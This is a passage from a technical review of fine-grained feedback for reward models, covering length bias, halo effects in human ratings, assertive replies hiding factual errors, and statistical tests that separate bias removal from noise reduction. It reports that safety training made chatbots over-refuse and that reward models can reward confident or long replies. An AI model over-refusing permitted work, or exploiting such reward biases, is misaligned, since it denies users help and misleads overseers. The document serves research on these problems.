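Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. In mathematics, a model trained on *FRACTAL*'s step scores got 24.2% of final answers right, compared with 18.9% for one trained on response labels. In question answering, overlap with reference answers rose slightly, from 42.8 to 43.2. According to the same table as printed, Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, rated the response-label model's answer as more relevant on 62.7% of questions and the *FRACTAL* model's on 37.3%. The paper nevertheless reports an overall improvement.

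The question-answering data come from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential case for finer feedback. People marked segments of each answer for particular kinds of error, and Makhija and colleagues describe a considerable improvement in training. These labels added new information because people judged the segments themselves, but that may not explain the whole improvement. Marking segments also gives the learning algorithm more labels per answer and the location of each problem, which would help even if the labels were no more accurate than an overall preference.

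In the table, the new segment labels reached 0.652, and preferences alone reached 0.511 on the same data. But the test labels came from the same annotation effort as the training labels, so any bias the annotators shared would count as accuracy.

### A reward model that rewrites the reply

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues report that a finer signal reduced length bias without any new annotation. Their reward model generates a reply instead of returning a number. It learns to produce the reply that the rater chose, whether it is given the rejected reply or the chosen one.

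The method scores a chatbot's reply by comparing it with what the reward model would write. Each token gets +1 until the first difference. After that, each token gets −1 if it differs from the reward model's next prediction and 0 if it matches.

They tried this on summaries of dialogues, with preference labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. The table compares models after reinforcement learning, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the starting model's.

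| Reward | Length (2B model) | Win rate | Length (7B model) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 147 | | 147 | |
| Ordinary reward model | 162 | 61% | 164 | 54% |
| Rewriting model, one total per reply | 145 | 80% | 144 | 78% |
| Rewriting model, a score per token | 149 | 83% | 145 | 81% |

The ordinary reward model made summaries 10% to 12% longer, while the rewriting model kept them close to their original length. The rewriting model did this even when the researchers added up its token scores and gave the chatbot only the total, which is as coarse as an ordinary reward. So the cause must be how the rewriting model learns or scores, rather than the finer reward.

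The finer-grained signal may avoid the length bias that ordinary training can add to what is already in the labels. The rewriting model learns what preferred summaries look like, including roughly how long they are, so a summary gains nothing by being longer than that. This would stop the chatbot from exaggerating GPT-4's preference for longer summaries, but any length bias in GPT-4's labels would remain.

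The scoring rule itself could also favour short replies. Suppose the first 30 tokens of a 150-token summary match the reward model's version and 40% of the remaining 120 differ from its predictions. The total is 30 − 48 = −18. Fifteen more tokens with the same proportion of differences would lower it to −24, whether or not they were useful. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative scores, the 2-billion-parameter model wrote nothing 68.5% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model 86% of the time. The positive scores counteract this, but some bias towards short replies may remain. If so, one bias is partly cancelling another, and the method could make replies too short where raters have no preference for length.

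The win rates can't show which explanation is right, because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the summaries. But the rewriting model is unlikely to have succeeded because the judge preferred longer summaries, since its summaries were shorter than those of the ordinary method.

Finer rewards did seem to matter in another experiment, on safety. Ordinary training for safe replies taught the chatbots to refuse too much. The 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, fell from −2.65 to −12.23. When the rewriting model gave one total score per reply, helpfulness fell to −8.22, and when it gave a score per token, helpfulness fell only to −4.03. Those last two runs used the same labels and reward model, so locating the good and bad tokens probably did reduce the excess refusals. A plausible reason is that the chatbot could learn which parts of a reply were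 unsafe without abandoning the rest. Over-refusal therefore arises at least partly in training, and finer placement can reduce it without new labels.

### Separate questions about each quality

Asking raters about accuracy, relevance and repetition separately produces new judgements. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters can judge such qualities independently.

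In their first study, one group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, and a different group marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and errors in reporting what the prompt said had much smaller effects. An overall score is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and a separate question about accuracy could in principle provide the missing information.

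The researchers also included replies to the wrong prompt. Raters should mark these as irrelevant, but the mismatch doesn't make a reply false or self-contradictory. The raters correctly marked the replies down for relevance and left their ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting unchanged. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions.

Hosking and colleagues blame first impressions, which would make this a case of the halo effect that the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. Some of the factuality marks may have a simpler explanation. A summary of the wrong article makes claims that the article on the screen doesn't support, and a rater could easily call those claims false. The instructions, however, told raters to judge facts regardless of the prompt, and gave a correct but irrelevant reply as an example that should pass for factuality. Under either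 explanation, the factuality labels partly measured relevance.

The finer questions had some effect on how people judged. Overall scores from raters who also checked for a list of errors tracked nearly every type of error more closely than scores from raters who hadn't seen the list. The list may have drawn attention to real faults, or the raters may just have kept their overall scores consistent with the boxes they had ticked.

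### Confident replies and missed errors

In their second study, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of replies by giving the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. They collected 1,500 texts. One group of people rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex each text was. The researchers themselves then checked a sample of 300 texts for each type of error.

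The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in every tone except the cautious one. Their labels ranked the three tones by accuracy in the reverse order of the researchers' labels, with authoritative replies as the most accurate instead of the least. Cautious replies had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

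The percentages are uncertain. If the 300 texts were spread evenly over the five conditions, each of the researchers' figures is based on about sixty texts, and the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three errors. The researchers also acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased. But crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive texts even when the assertiveness came from ordinary variation rather than a hidden instruction.

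The way the researchers combined the ratings may have widened the gap. They collected about four ratings of each text and, for errors, kept the most common answer, splitting ties. Suppose each rater notices a given error 30% of the time. There is an 8% chance that at least three of four notice it and a 26% chance of a tie. The combined label would then include the error only about 22% of the time, counting ties as half. As with a majority vote on preferences, more raters would make this worse.

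Tone affected crowdworkers' answers to some questions but not others. They also missed more cases of misreported information in authoritative replies, marking it in 2.6% of them, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%. They noticed repetition in only 1.2% of these replies, compared with 10.5% for the researchers. Tone had no significant effect on how they marked self-contradiction, relevance or formatting. A team therefore can't assume that a check on one quality covers the others.

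If a team trained a factuality reward model on these labels, it could learn to treat confident writing as accurate. Overall scores already tend to be higher for more assertive replies. The correlation was 0.68 even though different people supplied the two ratings, although better replies may also just sound more assured. Adding a separate factuality reward could therefore reward the chatbot twice for sounding sure. Hosking and colleagues saw a possible sign of this kind of training effect in Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Its replies were more assertive than those of Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differ in other ways too.

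Averaging the separate ratings reduces independent noise but doesn't remove a halo effect. Suppose a polished reply gets half a point too much on each of five qualities, and each rating also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.45, but the average is still half a point too high.

Detailed rubrics are meant to prevent this by making each question narrower. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, worked examples and trained raters to help, though only partly. The content of the questions probably matters more than their number. A rater can check whether every figure in a summary appears in the source article without forming a view of the whole summary. A rater asked to score accuracy from 1 to 5 has much more room to rely on a first impression, and the same could be true of a model acting as judge. The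 evidence from human raters is ambiguous. The lawyers' rubric scores in Yang and colleagues' study may have matched the intended order less well than their comparisons did because the scores were noisier, less swayed by length, or both.

### When the separate ratings agree

A developer with ratings on several qualities might trust the cases where the ratings agree. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this idea to choose training data in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*. (They are from Nanjing University and Alibaba's shopping business, and are not the Qwen researchers who studied step labels.) They found explicit conflicts between preferences in nearly 30% of samples in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with such ratings.

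Zhang and colleagues' method needs only one label per pair, on one quality. They train a small reward model for each quality and use it to predict which reply would win on that quality in all the other pairs. For a pair labelled on honesty, for example, the models for the other qualities each predict a gap between the chosen and rejected replies. The researchers then add up these gaps and keep the pairs with the highest totals, where the other qualities most strongly support the label.

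The difficulty is that all the small models may have learned to favour length, even though each trained on a narrow question. Suppose there are four qualities, and each of the three other models adds 0.3 to the gap when the chosen reply is longer and subtracts 0.3 when it is shorter. Take two pairs with equally good labels, each of which deserves a gap of 0.2 from every model:

- chosen reply longer: 3 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.5
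- chosen reply shorter: 3 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.3

The method keeps the first pair and probably drops the second. The longer reply then wins in a larger share of the selected data than of the original data, so a final model trained on the selection may have a stronger length bias than one trained on all the data. Agreement among the three models doesn't show that their preferences are correct, because all three make the same error.

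Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem and corrected the small models for length before using them. Selection worked less well without the correction. They don't report how strong the length preference was in each model, so the experiment shows that the bias carried over, but not how much of it.

They also tried selecting pairs from the dataset's ratings without using small models. They consider these ratings less susceptible to length bias, and the results are consistent with that. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, before and after an adjustment for length.

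| Training data from UltraFeedback | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| 30%, selected by ratings | 18.9% | 25.4% |
| 30%, selected by corrected small models | 21.0% | 26.1% |

The adjustment adds 6.5 points for selection by ratings and 5.1 for selection by small models, which suggests that the ratings led to somewhat shorter replies. Both selection methods beat training on all the data by either measure, so agreement between qualities was useful for choosing data here.

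Agreement among the ratings is a less useful guide to whether a halo has influenced them. Zhang and colleagues treat conflicts mainly as a problem of data quality, but some conflicts are correct, because a reply can be more accurate than its rival and less pleasant to read. A rater who notices both differences will give conflicting ratings, while one who goes by a first impression will give ratings that all favour the same reply. Keeping only the pairs where the ratings agree could therefore discard the more careful rater's work and keep the other's.

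## Tests that tell removal from smoothing

A reward model that picks the better output more often after a switch to finer labels may still be biased, because accuracy also rises when only the noise falls. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare attempts at computer tasks by scoring each one from 1 to 20. Using only the most likely score, as an ordinary model judge does, left 27% of comparisons tied. Averaging over the probabilities that the model gave to all twenty scores raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. The researchers point out that the finer scale gives the model no new information about the attempts. The gain is useful, but if the model had overrated long attempts before, it would presumably still overrate them.

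Accuracy can also fail to show that a bias is gone. In this invented example, the better of two replies deserves a lead of one point, but the reward model adds half a point to whichever reply is longer. The better reply is longer in half the pairs. The lead also includes random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the better reply.

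| Reward model | Better reply is longer | Better reply is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| Half the noise, same bias | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% |
| Same noise, no bias | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Halving the noise adds 12.6 points of accuracy, while removing the bias adds half a point. Halving the noise also increases how much better the reward model does when the better reply is the longer one, from 17 points to 24.

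A more elaborate accuracy score wouldn't solve this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that correct one bias in a reward model. It proves that two corrections can match on every score computed on a fixed set of replies, even if the tester knows each reply's true quality, while one improves the model trained with it and the other makes that model worse. The effect of a correction depends on which replies the trained model learns to write, and the fixed set may contain few like them.

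Narrower tests are more informative. Most of the six tests below need reference labels, a small set of careful judgements made independently of the signal under test. The two-by-two comparison comes first because it determines which labels to collect. The test of selecting harder comes last because it needs a trained reward model and many samples.

| Test | If the bias has gone | If only the noise has fallen | Main trap |
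|---|---|---|---|
| Vary source and granularity separately | Bias falls where the judgements are new | Bias is similar in all four cells | Cells differ in other ways |
| Score cases that the coarse label gets wrong | Fine signal corrects many of them | Fine signal repeats them | Chance errors and general strictness |
| Change one feature, hold quality fixed | Feature stops affecting the choice | Effect stays or grows | Noise can hide a preference |
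| Add labels and fit the error floor | Floor drops | Floor stays where it was | Noisy reference labels |
| Compare which items are wrong | Few old errors remain | Most remaining errors are old ones | Hard items cause shared errors |
| Select harder | Accuracy levels off above a well-averaged coarse signal | Accuracy levels off at the same height | Averages over unlike tasks |

### Vary source and granularity separately

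Replacing old coarse labels with new fine ones changes both the labels' level of detail and the question raters answer. The team with the rambling chatbot could separate these changes by preparing four sets of labels for the same replies. The first set is the raters' existing choices between whole replies, and the second is sentence scores fitted to those choices. For the other two sets, new raters consider whether each sentence tells the reader anything they need. One group records an answer for every sentence, and the other records only which reply is better overall.

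The team trains the same reward model on each set and measures how often it picks the longer of two equally good replies. The results might look like this (again, the figures are invented).

| Source | Whole replies | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Existing choices | 65% | 64% |
| New judgements | 56% | 52% |

The bias drops 13 points from the old choices to the new sentence labels, and new judgements of whole replies account for 9 of those points without any finer labels. Fitting sentence scores to the old choices accounts for 1 point, and the remaining 3 appear only when the team uses new judgements and finer labels together. A team that compared only the old choices with the new sentence labels might credit the finer labels with the whole drop. If the change had only reduced noise, all four figures would be close to 65%.

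Published experiments usually test only some combinations of label source and granularity. The Qwen team changed only the label source when it compared step labels from sampling with step labels from a model judge on the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues had no step labels derived from the answer key.

The comparison depends on how well the cells match. The team should assign raters to groups at random and use the same loss function throughout. It also has to decide what to hold equal, since a rater who scores every sentence spends longer on each reply and produces more labels. Using the same number of replies in each cell is right for finding out what the labels contain, but equal rater time is better for deciding which labels to buy.

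Even with matched replies, a reward model may give length too much weight when it has little else to learn from, so the cells with more labels could look less biased for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison with twice as many replies would help check this. If the gap between whole-reply and sentence labels closes, the finer labels were mostly helping the reward model learn from limited data.

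### Score only cases where the coarse label is known to be wrong

Most coarse labels are right, so an average over all cases mostly measures whether the fine signal is also right where the coarse label already was. A team can instead collect cases that the coarse label gets wrong and count how many the fine signal gets right. In mathematics, these cases are solutions with a correct answer but a faulty step. The Qwen team found that human labels worked far better than sampled labels on such solutions.

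Programming supplies many such cases. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, has a few tests for each problem, and a later version called HumanEval+ adds many more. A program that passes the original tests but fails the longer set has a wrong coarse label. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the two sets of tests on programs by 17 models. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. In general, the better a model was at the problems, the larger the share of its wrong programs that passed. A team should therefore collect these cases from the model it is currently training, because an older model's mistakes may be easier to catch.

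If the finer signal has lost its bias, it should correct many of these wrong labels, but if it has lost only noise, it should repeat most of them. This holds only if the coarse labels are wrong for a systematic reason. Suppose the team collects 100 pairs in which a single rater chose the worse reply. Most raters would make the same mistake on 60 of them but choose correctly on the other 40. Smoothing alone could correct those 40, so the fine signal could get 40% of the cases right with its bias unchanged. To prevent this, the team should ask several more raters about each pair and keep only the pairs that most of them get wrong. Labels from an answer key don't need this step, because the key marks a given answer the same way every time.

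A PRM can also appear to succeed just by being strict. One that rejects 40% of all solutions at random will reject about 40% of the lucky ones. The team therefore needs a matching set of cases in which the coarse label is right. Rejecting 40% of lucky solutions is a good result only if the PRM rejects far fewer sound ones, such as 5%.

### Change the suspected feature and hold quality fixed

If the team suspects a feature, it can change that feature and see whether the scores change. *One Bias After Another* tested length this way on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length with the same answer,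 which raised its average to 477 words.

Five reward models then compared the incorrect solution with each version of the correct one. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is long | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
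| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length. It did well on the long solutions, apparently because it favoured length. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to prevent a preference for long replies, penalised length instead.

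A simple correlation between score and length would not have revealed AllenAI-Llama-8B's length penalty. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, it gave higher scores to longer replies, with a correlation of 0.37. Yet it had the largest penalty for length in the controlled comparison. This may be because longer replies in the benchmark are often better. Holding correctness fixed removes much of that difference in quality, so the effect of length is easier to see.

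The same approach works for other features. When the researchers opened correct answers with an expression of doubt, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. When they added a user's wrong guess to questions that a reward model would otherwise get right, the models favoured that guess 24% to 63% of the time.

The team can compare a coarse signal with a fine one by running both on the same pairs. Suppose the team has 400 pairs of equally good replies, and the coarse signal picks the longer reply in 65% of them. The standard error of a share p from n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table compares two possible results for the fine signal, assuming the measurements are independent.

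| Signal | Picks the longer reply | Standard error | Fall from 65% | Standard error of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 65% | 2.4 points | | |
| Fine, first possible result | 64% | 2.4 points | 1 point | 3.4 points |
| Fine, second possible result | 52% | 2.5 points | 13 points | 3.5 points |

A fall of 13 points is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the team can't yet conclude that no bias remains, because the 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from 47% to 57%. At the top of that range, the fine signal would still have nearly half of the original 15-point bias. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,500 pairs.

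A result of 64% looks like smoothing, but the range for the fall runs from about −6 to +8 points, so the fine signal might have removed half the bias. Because both signals scored the same pairs, the team can get a much narrower range by counting only the pairs on which the signals disagree. If the fine signal switches from the longer reply to the shorter one in 14 pairs and the other way in 10, the fall is still (14 − 10)/400, or 1 point, but its standard error is roughly √(14 + 10)/400, or 1.2 points. The top of the range is then about 3.4 points, which rules out removal of more than a quarter of the bias.

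Noise can also produce the good result. A signal that copied the coarse choice in 13% of pairs and chose at random in the rest would pick the longer reply 52% of the time. To rule this out, the team should include pairs with a real difference in quality and confirm that the fine signal still picks the better reply. It should also average several fine scores for each reply, because noise can hide a preference. After averaging, a signal that has only been smoothed may pick the longer reply more often than the coarse one did.

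Rewriting a reply to change its length usually changes other things too. A longer solution may contain a new mistake or explain a step better. It may also pick up the style of the model that rewrote it, and *One Bias After Another* found that reward models react weakly to the styles of particular language models. Using several rewriters, and shortening long replies as well as lengthening short ones, makes it less likely that one of these side effects explains the result.

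### Add labels and look for a floor

The team can estimate a bias from the level at which the error stops falling as it averages more labels. It collects many independent labels for each of a few hundred items that also have reference labels. It then draws random subsets of n labels per item, averages each subset, and records the mean squared difference from the reference value. The expected result is

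error(n) = b² + v/n,

where b is the bias and v is the variance of a single label. If the team plots the error against 1/n, the points should lie near a straight line. The line meets the axis at b², the error that would remain with unlimited labels.

A smoothed fine-grained signal might have a bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.015, while a debiased but much noisier one might have a bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.25.

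| Labels per item | Smoothed signal | Debiased signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0240 | 0.0254 |
| 40 | 0.0229 | 0.0066 |
| 160 | 0.0226 | 0.0020 |
| 640 | 0.0225 | 0.0008 |

With ten labels per item, the smoothed signal looks slightly better. With forty, it has more than three times the error of the other.

Two points are enough for a rough fit. Multiplying the formula by n gives n × error(n) = b²n + v, so subtracting one point from another eliminates v:

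b² = [40 × error(40) − 10 × error(10)] / (40 − 10).

Before rounding, this gives 0.0225 for the smoothed signal and 0.0004 for the debiased one. Their square roots are the biases, 0.15 and 0.02. In practice the team should fit a line through many points, because each point contains sampling error. If the coarse signal's floor is also 0.0225, switching to the smoothed signal did not change the size of the bias. Squaring hides the direction of the bias, so the team should also check whether the remaining errors favour longer replies.

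The floor depends on where the additional labels come from. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts from the same model judge helped less as the number of votes grew. It suggests starting with three to five votes, because more votes can't correct errors that the judge makes consistently. A second judge that makes different errors might lower the floor by cancelling some of the first judge's errors. The team should therefore use the same mix of judges or raters for the coarse and fine signals.

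Noise in the reference labels can create a floor even when there is no bias. If each reference value is the average of 25 yes-or-no judgements, its variance can be as high as 0.25/25, or 0.01. A variance of 0.01 adds 0.01 to every point on the plot, which looks like a bias of 0.10. The team can estimate this amount from the disagreement among the reference judges and subtract it.

A reward model's error plotted against training set size is harder to interpret, because the curve can flatten when the model is too small or the training method is poor, and it may not follow the 1/n formula at all. Fitting the raw labels first is safer. If their error floor is low and the reward model's is high, the bias probably arises in training.

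### Check whether the errors fall on the same items

Two signals can have similar error rates but be wrong on different items. To measure the overlap, the team takes a random sample of items with reference labels and marks where each signal is wrong. Suppose that, of 1,000 items, the coarse signal is wrong on 200 and the fine one on 150. If the errors were unrelated, both signals would be wrong on about 0.20 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 30 items. If they are both wrong on 120, then 80% of the fine signal's errors are also in the coarse signal, and the improvement probably came mostly from removing noise. If they are both wrong on about 30, little of the old error pattern remains.

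Two unrelated signals will both tend to fail on hard items, which raises their expected overlap. Say half the items are easy and both signals are wrong on 5% of them. On the hard half, the coarse signal is wrong on 35% and the fine one on 25%. The totals are still 200 and 150 errors, but the expected overlap is 500 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.35 × 0.25, or 45. The team should calculate the expected overlap within groups of similar difficulty before deciding that an overlap of 120 is too high.

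*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes such a comparison, testing whether language-model judges repeat the mistakes of cheaper, faster "decision models". On the errors one decision model was most confident about, the judges gave the same wrong answer in 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%), compared with an expected 47.9%.

The study also shows that counting repeated answers can miss a shared bias. On the ELLIPSE dataset, the judges repeated the decision model's answers no more often than expected, yet all 36 of their verdicts were wrong in the same direction as the model's. In 20 of them, the judges were even further below the correct mark than the model, so these verdicts didn't count as repeats. When labels have several levels, the team should compare the direction of the errors as well as the exact answers.

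A large overlap doesn't prove that someone derived the fine labels from the coarse ones, because strong language models make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the most accurate judges it tested, which came from different companies, made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If a team used one such model for the coarse labels and another for the fine ones, the fine labels would be new but could still contain most of the old bias.

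A small overlap can also be misleading, because the fine signal may have replaced the old errors with new systematic ones. In the example with 30 shared errors, the fine signal made 120 errors that the coarse one didn't. If most of those 120 involve short replies, the fine signal may have overcorrected.

### Select harder

Best-of-N puts more pressure on a signal as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a candidate that the reward model overrates. Agrawal and colleagues proved a theorem about how much this can limit accuracy. In their setting, the reward model either accepts or rejects each solution, and Best-of-N returns an accepted one.

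Let p be the base rate, the share of sampled solutions that are correct, and let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts. Suppose first that it accepts every correct solution. Then:

- A sampled solution is correct and accepted with probability p.
- It is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a.
- An accepted solution is therefore correct with probability p / (p + (1 − p)a).
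- Writing q for p + (1 − p)a, the chance that the reward model accepts at least one of N solutions is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

If it accepts none, they are all wrong, because it never rejects a correct one. So

accuracy = [1 − (1 − q)^N] × p / (p + (1 − p)a).

As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the accuracy approaches p / (p + (1 − p)a). This ceiling is below 1 whenever the reward model accepts some wrong solutions.

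Now suppose that the reward model never accepts a wrong solution but rejects a share m of the correct ones. It accepts each sample with probability p(1 − m). The chance that it accepts none of N samples is (1 − p(1 − m))^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows unless the reward model rejects every correct solution. False negatives alone therefore slow the approach to perfect accuracy but don't prevent it. With p = 0.5 and an error rate of 30%, the accuracy is as follows.

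| Samples | Only false positives | Only false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 76% | 86% |
| 16 | 77% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 77% | 100% |

False negatives do more harm when there are also false positives. Iyengar derives a more general ceiling, pt / (pt + (1 − p)a), where t is the share of correct solutions that the reward model accepts. With a at 0.30, lowering t from 1 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 77% to 70%.

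The theorem doesn't separate bias from noise. A false-positive rate of 0.30 could mean that every wrong solution has a 30% chance of acceptance each time the reward model scores it. It could also mean that the same 30% of wrong solutions get through every time. Repeated independent scoring distinguishes the two. If the errors are random, a majority of five scores accepts a wrong solution with probability

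10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

With p at 0.5, the ceiling then rises from 0.77 to 0.86. If the errors are systematic, the false-positive rate stays at 0.30 and the ceiling at 0.77.

So a higher ceiling under the fine signal isn't enough to show that a bias is gone. The team should score each candidate repeatedly with each signal separately, until further scores stop changing the result. If both signals level off at 0.86, the finer labels achieved no more than averaging would have. If the fine signal reaches 0.95, it has corrected errors that averaging couldn't.

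Iyengar reports results close to both extremes. He compared the verdict of one language-model judge, picked at random from eight, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and best-of-N accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the majority accepted slightly more wrong answers (53.4% compared with 50.7%), and accuracy hardly changed. On a third of the wrong answers there, at least six of the eight judges made the same mistake of accepting the answer, which a majority vote doesn't correct.

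*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) explains how scoring each item twice can indicate whether more scoring would help. Two judges can both be right 70% of the time but make different kinds of errors. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every item, its two verdicts agree 58% of the time, and a majority of three is right 78% of the time. If a judge is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the rest, its verdicts always agree, and a majority of any size is still right 70% of the time. High agreement between repeated scores therefore means that more scoring won't help much.

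Averaging over unlike tasks can distort the test. Judges may be more lenient on some tasks than others, so a ceiling calculated from overall rates may differ from the average of the tasks' individual ceilings. On GPQA with 64 samples, a forecast from overall rates put the gain from nine scores at 10.0 points, about twice the real gain. The team should calculate rates separately for each task that has enough samples.

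The formula also assumes an accept-or-reject verdict. When the reward model gives a continuous score, Best-of-N picks from the top of the range, so its accuracy depends on how often the highest-scoring solutions are correct, which can differ sharply from average accuracy. In Iyengar's data, selecting by one combined score gave correct answers 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, where selecting by a single judge's verdict did better.

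The team also has to grade the chosen solutions on their reasoning as well as their final answers. Reinforcement learning is an even harder test. When Agrawal and colleagues used PRISM's scores instead of the original PRM's to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on grade-school problems but fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on a set of olympiad problems.

### What the tests can miss

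Reference labels may share the bias. Suppose the careful judges also pick the longer of two equally good replies 57% of the time. A fine-grained signal that does the same would then look perfect, and one that picks the longer reply 50% of the time, the correct rate, would look biased against long replies. Even researchers who check texts themselves can't be sure of avoiding this, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledged about their own marks.

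Using a panel of model judges as the reference is cheaper but offers less protection than the panel's size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the ten judges in its main panel were worth only about 3.5 independent ones because their errors were correlated. Of the combinations it tested, mixing the strongest commercial models with openly available ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

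A reference that doesn't depend on opinion is better still. For example, a program can run code against extra tests, or a researcher can plant a known error in a sound solution. When the reference has to come from judges, the team can test them on the lengthened replies from the controlled comparison. If their verdicts change when only the length has changed, they have the bias too.

The tests also find only biases that someone looks for. For example, changing the length of a reply can't reveal a preference for flattery. Tests based on reference labels are broader, but they can detect only errors that the reference judges recognise, on the kinds of items in the sample. Correcting for length may also shift the bias to another feature, such as how confident a reply sounds. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running Best-of-N or reinforcement learning from at least two different starting models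 and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting replies. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to confirm that the bias had been removed rather than moved or overcorrected.

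## Correcting a bias that finer labels have kept

If tests show that finer labels have reduced only the noise, collecting more of them won't remove the bias. If the bias arose in training, the team can change the training, for example by using PRISM's matched comparisons. If the bias is in the labels, the team can pay for better judgements or correct the labels it has.

In the earlier example, where raters choose the longer of two equally good replies 65% of the time, the expected squared error never falls below 0.15², or 0.0225, however many labels are averaged. With unbiased yes-or-no labels, the error falls toward zero as labels are added. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the expected squared error is 0.25/11, or 0.0227, with eleven labels and 0.25/12, or 0.0208, with twelve, which is lower than any number of biased labels can reach.

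The break-even number of labels is 0.25 divided by the squared bias, so it rises quickly as the bias shrinks, from 100 for a bias of 0.05 to 2,500 for a bias of 0.01.

Unbiased judgements also cost more than ordinary labels. Suppose each costs ten times as much. The table shows the squared error when the team spends the same budget on one kind or the other.

| Budget, in ordinary labels | Ordinary labels | Unbiased labels |
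|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0339 | 0.1250 |
| 100 | 0.0248 | 0.0250 |
| 1,000 | 0.0227 | 0.0025 |

The smallest budget covers only two unbiased labels, and their noise adds more error than the ordinary labels' bias does. Finer labels are a sensible choice here, since twenty of the five-level labels from the earlier example would have an error of about 0.023. With the largest budget, the unbiased labels are far better, because almost all the ordinary labels' error is bias.

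Few teams collect even twenty labels on one pair. But a reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once, and a preference for longer answers that is present across all of them doesn't average out. For a bias like that, a few hundred careful judgements usually help more than another large batch of ordinary ones. Noise matters more for rare kinds of prompt, which have few relevant labels. All of this assumes that someone can judge the work reliably, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt for some safety research.

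### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

The careful judgements don't have to replace the old labels. Suppose the team has 10,000 pairs, each with one rater's choice, and wants to know how often the longer reply is really better. The raters chose it 65% of the time. Careful judges then audit 100 more pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On these, ordinary raters chose the longer reply 66% of the time and the judges chose it 51% of the time. The estimated bias is 0.66 − 0.51 = 0.15, and the corrected value is

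0.65 − (0.66 − 0.51) = 0.50.

The team subtracts the judges' 0.51 from 0.66 rather than 0.65 because 0.51 and 0.66 come from the same 100 pairs. If those pairs happen to contain unusually good long replies, both figures rise, so their difference changes less than it would with 0.65.

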